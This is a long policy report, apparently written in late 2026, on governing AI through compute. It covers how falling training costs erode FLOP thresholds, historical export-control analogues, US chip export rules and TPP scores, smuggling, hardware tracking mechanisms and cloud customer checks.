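C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in log 10 / log g years. That takes about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6. By then, a law that covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it were just as capable as the models that prompted the law, unless legislators had lowered the threshold tenfold.

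Estimates of g differ widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and their co-authors found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI published in December 2025, found higher rates, though they were broadly consistent with earlier work.

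The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued that the true figure might be as high as 60. Scher's figure measures how fast compute requirements fall for a later developer trying to match what someone has already achieved. That developer can use better data and the answers of stronger models as well as better algorithms, so the estimates may differ partly because they measure different things.

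| Fall in required compute per year | Time until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

At the lowest rate, a legislature could keep up by revising its threshold every few years, but at the highest, the threshold would be out of date before most bills become law. The last row assumes that an extraordinary rate lasts for two years, which nobody has shown, though even a few months of it would matter. Catching up is arguably the right thing for a regulator to measure, since learning from someone else's model doesn't make a developer's own model less dangerous.

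President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A capability that took that much compute to train when he signed the order would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, in October 2026, if g were 3, or 4.6 × 10²³ if g were 6. These figures cover only training compute, and developers can also add capability after training.

Cheaper chips make it harder to keep a capability scarce through cost. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a quarter years, it grows by a factor of about 1.36 a year. With g at 3, the cost of reproducing a capability then falls about fourfold a year, reaching a tenth of its starting level in around 1.6 years, instead of 2.1 without cheaper chips. The threshold doesn't change, because it is set in operations rather than dollars, but more people can afford to work just below it.

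All this applies to a fixed level of capability, but developers of the most capable models use efficiency gains to build better models, not just to train the old ones more cheaply. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, Sastry and colleagues expect the leading ones to come from a few organisations with huge clusters, which regulators can still find. A compute threshold can therefore still cover the leading developers even when others can match the leaders' capabilities from two years earlier without reaching it.

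Which of these matters more depends on the danger. If the worry is a military advantage over a rival, being ahead may matter more. If the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger remains when a better model appears. Controls on compute mostly just delay dangers of this second kind. Suppose a group can afford a training run of at most 10²⁵ FLOP, and a dangerous capability has just appeared at 10²⁶. The table's middle column shows how long others have to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would have less time if someone published or stole the weights.

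Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year. If g is 3, the compute needed for a given capability could fall threefold between annual reviews, and a margin in the original threshold could absorb that drop. But to keep covering the same capability for four years, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The rule would then apply to many more developers, including some that would struggle to afford lawyers and audits.

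### Three earlier controls on technology

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated these restrictions through a committee called CoCom, which they dissolved in 1994. Supercomputers were governable because they were large, a few American and Japanese firms made nearly all of them, and officials could set a limit in operations per second. Even so, *Advanced AI Governance* lists the controls as a regime that degraded because officials struggled to update them as fast as hardware improved.

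American export limits on computers rose quickly after the Cold War. From January 1996, American firms needed a licence to sell civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia a computer that could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million, about 27 times as high, which works out to growth by a factor of about 1.7 each year. It had little choice, because ordinary business machines were reaching the old limits. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already called the system ineffective. The rules applied to single machines, so a buyer could link together many that needed no licence.

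So far, AI chips are easier to tell apart from ordinary hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But the weakness that the auditors found could return if developers learned to train large models across thousands of gaming chips or many small data centres, because a rule written for big clusters would not cover this training. Officials also raised the limits on computers to stop restricting products that had become common, whereas a regulator who wants to keep a given AI capability under control has to lower the threshold.

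Cryptography, the science of secret codes, was harder to control from the start. In the 1970s, the US government failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm that became a foundation of secure communication on the internet. But it kept treating encryption as a weapon under its export laws, so companies couldn't freely sell strong encryption products even to customers in allied countries. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995, a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

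That line was measurable, but it failed because the government couldn't keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Investigators spent three years on the case and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's code as a book, exported it and scanned it back into computers. Foreign firms could write strong encryption of their own, so the rules mainly hurt American sellers. *Advanced AI Governance* also credits open-source software and European anger at American spying with the change in policy. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

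The comparison with encryption suggests that controls on published AI algorithms would work poorly. It fits trained models less well, because anyone with a textbook and a computer could write an encryption program, while training a leading model takes a data centre. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, however, they spread as easily as the encryption program PGP did.

Nuclear controls have lasted longest. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting states formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sales of sensitive materials and equipment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check states' records of nuclear material and visit their plants. *Advanced AI Governance* reports that 74 states have decided to build or use reactors and that 69 of these were at some time considered potentially able to pursue weapons. Ten acquired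 weapons, and seven started weapons programmes but abandoned them.

Export controls only partly explain this remarkable record. Treaties, moral norms, American pressure on allies and domestic politics also played a part, and between 14 and 23 states seem to have deliberately chosen not to use their facilities for weapons. Some states and suppliers also got around the controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear secrets and equipment to other states, and North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal networks.

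Nuclear controls could survive such leaks because a state with a stolen design still had to produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and practical skill that no document fully conveys. For decades the IAEA has used the same figure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a state might make a bomb. The amount of material needed has not fallen at anything like the rate of AI's compute requirements, which drop threefold each year.

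AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on one company. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. In other respects AI looks harder to control. Border guards can detect uranium because it is radioactive, but the instruments they use can't detect chips. Enriched uranium also has few uses, while the same chips can train a chatbot, a medical model or a weapon system, and thousands of companies want them.

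The biggest difference is that enriching uranium produces a quantity of metal, which a state uses up or guards, while a 10²⁶ FLOP training run produces a file of model weights that can be copied. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip the training and needs only moderate expertise and far less compute to run the model. The effectiveness of chip controls therefore also depends on how well developers guard their weights.

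## How does control over AI chips work as a lever?

Governments control AI chips mainly by deciding who may buy them and who may buy the machines that make them. The United States does most of this. Few of the leading factories are on its territory, but its export rules also cover foreign goods that depend on American technology.

### The hardware chain and its governments

The table gives the best-known firms at each stage of the hardware chain and the tools that governments use on them.

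| Stage | Main firms | Where they are based | Government tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Dutch export licences, under US pressure |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | US and Japanese export licences |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | US licences for chips from unapproved designers |
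| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | US export controls since December 2024 |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | The same US licences as for fabrication |
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | US chip licences; Chinese subsidies and import limits |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn | United States, Taiwan | US licences for computers that contain controlled chips |

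The US government can control the export of chips made in foreign factories through its foreign direct product rules. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under US export law if the factory used certain American software or equipment, as leading factories do. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, may therefore need US permission to supply a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened them and also covered some high-bandwidth memory, without which a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

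Fabrication is hard to police because a front company can order chips for a firm that couldn't buy them itself. BIS has responded by making the factories check their customers. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the rule BIS issued in November 2026, chip factories and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is approved or "authorized". Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

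### From a chip's score to a licence

Export control starts with a score called total processing performance (TPP). US regulations define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, added up over all its processing units. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations and explains the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips both perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so each scores

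2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score stable when it works with shorter numbers. The H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but its score is still about 15,800 (1,980 × 8).

The main threshold is a score of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Chips that score at least 1,600 face the same rules if their performance density (the score divided by the chip area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Somewhat weaker chips fall into a lower tier with lighter rules.

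Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 sellers needed a licence to supply chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, so a sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt required a licence.

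BIS then decides each application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses, while under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without starting from a refusal. The licence requirement still applies after the first sale, so a dealer in Malaysia needs US permission to re-export a controlled chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

Enforcement is the weakest step because somebody first has to notice that the chips have moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export rules depend on detecting diversion through third countries but don't provide a way to do it. Once a violation is found, BIS can fine offenders or put a foreign company on its Entity List, which makes it hard for the company to buy American goods, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

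### US policy from 2022 to December 2026

The first controls, from October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded by slowing the connections on its A100 chip and selling the modified version in China as the A800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule dropped the test of connection speed and added one of performance density.

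NVIDIA then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 where the lower tier can begin. But the H20 has fast memory, which makes it much better at running models than one would expect from its score. Both episodes show that designers can use a published threshold to work out exactly what they may build.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule, combined broad licence requirements with exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no security concerns. It also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the bureau announced it would not enforce the rule.

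President Trump's administration changed course several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip, then agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's finance chief said in August that the government had published no regulation to put this into law. In December 2025, Trump said that NVIDIA could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent cut for the government.

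BIS turned that announcement into a licensing policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews exports to China case by case if a chip scores less than 21,000 and its memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits. So does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, while NVIDIA's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and doesn't. An applicant must also show that:

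- American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders
- shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States
- the buyer will stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 has to travel from the factory in Taiwan to America and then to China. The detour makes the testing possible and lets the government collect its money as a 25 per cent import tariff. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation a day after BIS released the rule. The charge may take this form because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

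None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting controlled chips in another country. BIS addressed that in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the first section's example, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppliers can therefore provide enough computing power for ordinary business use without a licence, but not enough to train the largest models.

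According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the restriction can also apply to chips already in place, so a foreign data centre may need permission if it starts renting them to Chinese firms on this scale. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt in the first five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

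Members of Congress want to make some of these controls harder for a president to relax. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for chips above one performance level, ban sales of chips above a second level to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. He endorsed the argument that it would limit the president's ability to position the country against China.

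By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland describes the three bills in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply the controls to foreign companies. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

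### Sales, smuggling and Chinese progress

China's share of NVIDIA's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024 and 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). But sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, so the share fell over those years because NVIDIA's sales elsewhere grew even faster. These totals include products that needed no licence, so they are a poor measure of how many powerful chips China received.

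The H200 policy had less effect than its supporters or critics expected, because Beijing limited imports. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from Reuters, as reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

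In the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes.

Chip smuggling is hard to measure because the known cases are the ones that failed. Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. His office had reason to stress the problem, since he was promoting a bill to reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Together, those deals would be worth at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The full amount may be much larger. In March 2026, US prosecutors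 charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But Haydn Belfield, a researcher cited by Ansari, writes that diversion is relatively small by most assessments.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a newer study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The researchers interpreted these patterns as traces of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed NVIDIA to sell to China. If the method is sound, it shows that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips, but not whether they smuggled them or rented them abroad. Renting on a large scale did not require a licence until November 2026.

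Assessments of Chinese hardware conflict partly because they cover different stages of production. One source in Ansari's review finds domestic chips approaching recent Western designs, while another puts China's manufacturing generations behind in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Both can be right, because a country may be able to design good chips but not make enough of them. The first source also reports that Chinese models perform competitively within months of leading American releases. That could mean the controls have failed, or that Chinese developers are getting more out of scarce chips and would be further ahead without the controls.

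### Do the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of tight controls argue that compute is the main input in which the United States still leads. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* argues that China already has the talent, data and electricity, so selling it chips removes its remaining disadvantage. The behaviour of Chinese companies gives this some support, since they would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones if Huawei could supply all they needed. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", though he had an interest in getting it relaxed.

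Critics answer that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Every NVIDIA chip that a Chinese company can't buy is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms intensified work on their own processors after 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C still trails NVIDIA's chips but is increasingly usable for training and running models. According to the same account, some US officials came to think that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's push for chip independence.

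The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are evidence against that hope. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing held most of them back to protect its own industry, so easing the controls did not restore China's dependence. But this doesn't show what would have happened without the controls, because by 2026 Chinese officials had seen for three years how quickly Washington could cut off supplies. Beijing had also wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

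The effect of a ban on NVIDIA's chips depends on what limits Chinese production. The ban helps Huawei grow if Huawei lacks customers, but if it lacks lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, extra demand can't produce many more chips until Chinese suppliers learn to make the machines and memory too. Controls on chips therefore cause less substitution when controls on equipment and memory also hold, which requires cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari cites, very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation, while lax ones invite evasion. The model doesn't establish which effect is stronger in China today.

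### Mechanisms built into the hardware

Export controls apply when a chip is sold, but the chip may work for years afterwards. Engineers have therefore proposed ways to track or restrict chips in use. Ansari collected 20 mechanisms, including some administrative measures that work alongside the hardware, and rated each by the most advanced version its developers had publicly documented. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

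| Purpose | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud firms' usage and billing records | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Electricity monitoring | Deployable for rough detection |
| Monitoring | Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
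| Monitoring | Checking a chip's location | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and trade-data analysis | Near-term; trade data deployable |
| Verification | Protected area on the chip that certifies what it ran | Needs research |
| Verification | Training logs that inspectors can replay | Needs research |
| Verification | Separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case | Needs research |
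| Verification | Remote checks of a chip's digital certificate | Near-term; needs research against determined attackers |
| Verification | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative |
| Verification | On-site inspection | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Refusal of cloud access | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it |
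| Enforcement | Off-switches in the chip | Needs research |
| Enforcement | Remote slowing or disabling | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Enforcement | Export controls | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licences for large training runs | Deployable as reporting; in hardware, needs research |
| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Deployable; full production controls near-term |

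Most chip controls that work today rely on records, inspections and permits. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as a trustworthy count of the operations a chip has performed, still require research.

Location checks are closest to use because they rest on simple physics. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after t seconds means that the chip is at most

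d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and could not pass as a local one. It can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't seem closer unless someone copies its key to a nearby device.

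Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the tracking duties in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. But on 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government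 audits.

The Chip Security Act may achieve less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of signals from the chip. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is a fair point unless the department insists on short notice. Location checks also wouldn't reveal that a customer in China was remotely using a chip that was correctly located in Malaysia.

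Off-switches would go further. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small circuits on a chip would each stop an essential function unless a regulator renewed its licence. Each circuit needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A milder scheme described by RAND researchers would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired.

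Time is a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a system for counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if companies had started in April 2026, the system would not be in general use before late 2031, and possibly not until 2034. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated, and a few governments may be less able to insist on such features.

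### Attackers and objections

Anyone who owns a chip can try to break its controls, and Ansari groups attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid a reporting duty would probably tamper with software, which existing protections can largely prevent if manufacturers use them properly. A well-funded group could measure a chip's power use to find its secret key, or disturb its voltage to get past a licence check. A state laboratory could rewire individual chips with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. A state could do more damage by planting a back door during design or manufacture, since every copy would then contain it.

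Ansari therefore argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and smaller groups, and ensures that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, but the method only works if someone visits the site.

Privacy is a problem even when the technology works. Counting operations or logging a training run can reveal a customer's business plans or military research. Protected areas on chips could prove a single fact about a run, such as that it stayed below a limit, without disclosing the model or the data. But in the versions Ansari reviewed, they covered only one chip at a time, and a leading training run uses thousands.

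Governments may object most strongly to remote control. If the United States could disable chips in Brazil or India, it would gain power over those countries' hospitals and banks as well as their AI developers. Anyone who stole the signing keys would gain the same power. Beijing cited security risks when it told companies not to buy the H20, and a built-in off-switch would give it and other governments a stronger case for buying elsewhere. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve each use, so that no single country could cut off the rest. Nobody has built such a system or settled which governments would belong to the group.

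## How is the use of computing power governed once chips are in data centres?

A customer in Shanghai can remotely use a chip in a Malaysian data centre, so controls on shipments don't determine who uses it or for what. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute to make AI development visible, allocate computing power among users, and enforce rules.

Governments already do some of each. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which would make computing capacity more visible. Britain, the European Union and the United States allocate compute by giving researchers time on publicly funded machines. An example of enforcement is the US rule of November 2026, under which overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms must get a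 licence or lose access to further chips.

### What officials can see

The number of chips in a building shows what its owner could do, but most developers rent chips from cloud firms. These firms know how much each customer uses because they bill by the chip-hour. At the rate used in the first section, 10,000 chips running for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer who has rented fewer chips for a shorter time, and has no other supplier, can't have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model.

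Billing records don't show what the chips computed. Sastry and colleagues suggest that network traffic could help officials tell training from inference without looking at anyone's data, since a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

A regulator who collected such records from every leading developer would know more about the state of AI than any single company, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Staff who later joined an AI company would take some knowledge of its competitors with them. But secrecy is risky too. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers put pressure on American politicians to build more missiles, and Sastry and colleagues fear that unexplained data centres could have a similar effect.

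### Compute thresholds

A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, using the formula from the first section. A model with 400 billion weights (parameters) and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the threshold of 10²⁶ that President Biden's order used and California and New York later adopted. The numbers are close to those Meta published in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

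A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute, because many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, so it would fall below the European threshold despite being larger.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
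|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | In force | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | In force | Disclosures at release and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports from large developers |
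| President Biden's 2023 order | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government, including safety test results |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP of capacity for firms from restricted countries | In force since 19 November 2026 | An export licence |

A model that exceeds the European compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, so the threshold serves as a first filter. Britain has no statutory threshold, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the British approach as emerging and non-statutory.

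The last row of the table uses TPP, the score in US export rules, which measures how fast a group of chips can work, while the training thresholds in the other rows are based on the total operations used to train one model. A slow cluster can therefore cross a training threshold if it runs long enough. The roughly 750 H100s that Chinese companies can rent from one data centre without a licence would reach the European threshold in a little over a year.

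Developers can stay under a training threshold by building on existing models, or by using less compute in training and more when the model runs (inference). California's law partly covers the first method because it adds the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) to the original total. The second is harder to deal with because, Ansari finds, the European, British and revoked US federal instruments impose no duties on inference. He suggests, without having measured it, that a capability might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts or longer reasoning.

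A regulator can offset better training methods by lowering the number, but no training threshold, however low, counts what happens after training.

### Cloud firms as intermediaries

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud firms should help govern the developers who rent from them. Ansari summarises the proposal as four roles: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. If a developer rented 20,000 chips for three months, the cloud firm would protect the developer's model weights from theft while they were on its servers, and record who rented the chips and how much they used. It would also check the developer's claims about the run, for example that it stayed below a reported amount of compute. If the developer broke the rules, the firm would cut off its access.

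Curl and Rozenshtein point to several advantages of governing computing power through cloud firms. These firms already measure use, and the largest are American, whereas the chip supply chain runs through several allied countries. They can also cut off a customer at once, much as a bank freezes an account, while a ban on chip sales takes time to hurt a company that already has chips.

Sastry and colleagues add that a cloud firm could demand the results of an audit before it lets a developer deploy a model on a large scale. They would not leave that decision to the cloud firms, because a firm that turns away a developer loses a large customer. Some cloud firms also train models themselves or own shares in developers, so they would be inspecting competitors or their own investments. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that close monitoring could expose training techniques that developers treat as trade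 secrets, and that officials could cut off compute to companies the governing party dislikes.

Most of these roles require the cloud firm to know who its customers are. Banks have long had to check this under "know your customer" rules, and US governments have tried to extend the idea to computing since President Trump's order of January 2021. President Biden's order of 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who train large models. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule that would require cloud firms to determine which users are foreign and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and login times.

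The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that the firms would have to hand over subscriber details that the Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. It also pointed out that the firms would have to ask American customers for proof that they were American.

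In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described these requirements as "in flux". They listed licences for large training runs as speculative and a separate 2024 plan as proposed. That plan would have made cloud firms and their clients report on frontier AI development and safety tests. The customer checks that do bind companies come from export law. For example, the January 2026 policy published in the Federal Register requires Chinese chip buyers to carry out "rigorous" customer checks.

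### The rule on rented chips

For years the United States treated rented computing as outside its export controls. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

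This mattered little until the government restricted chip sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this business by controlling the hardware, through the licence requirement described in the previous section. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows. To show that it doesn't know of any restricted use, the supplier must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. National Law Review explains that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

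Data centre operators may have to check more than their own customers, because a Chinese company could rent computing power through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

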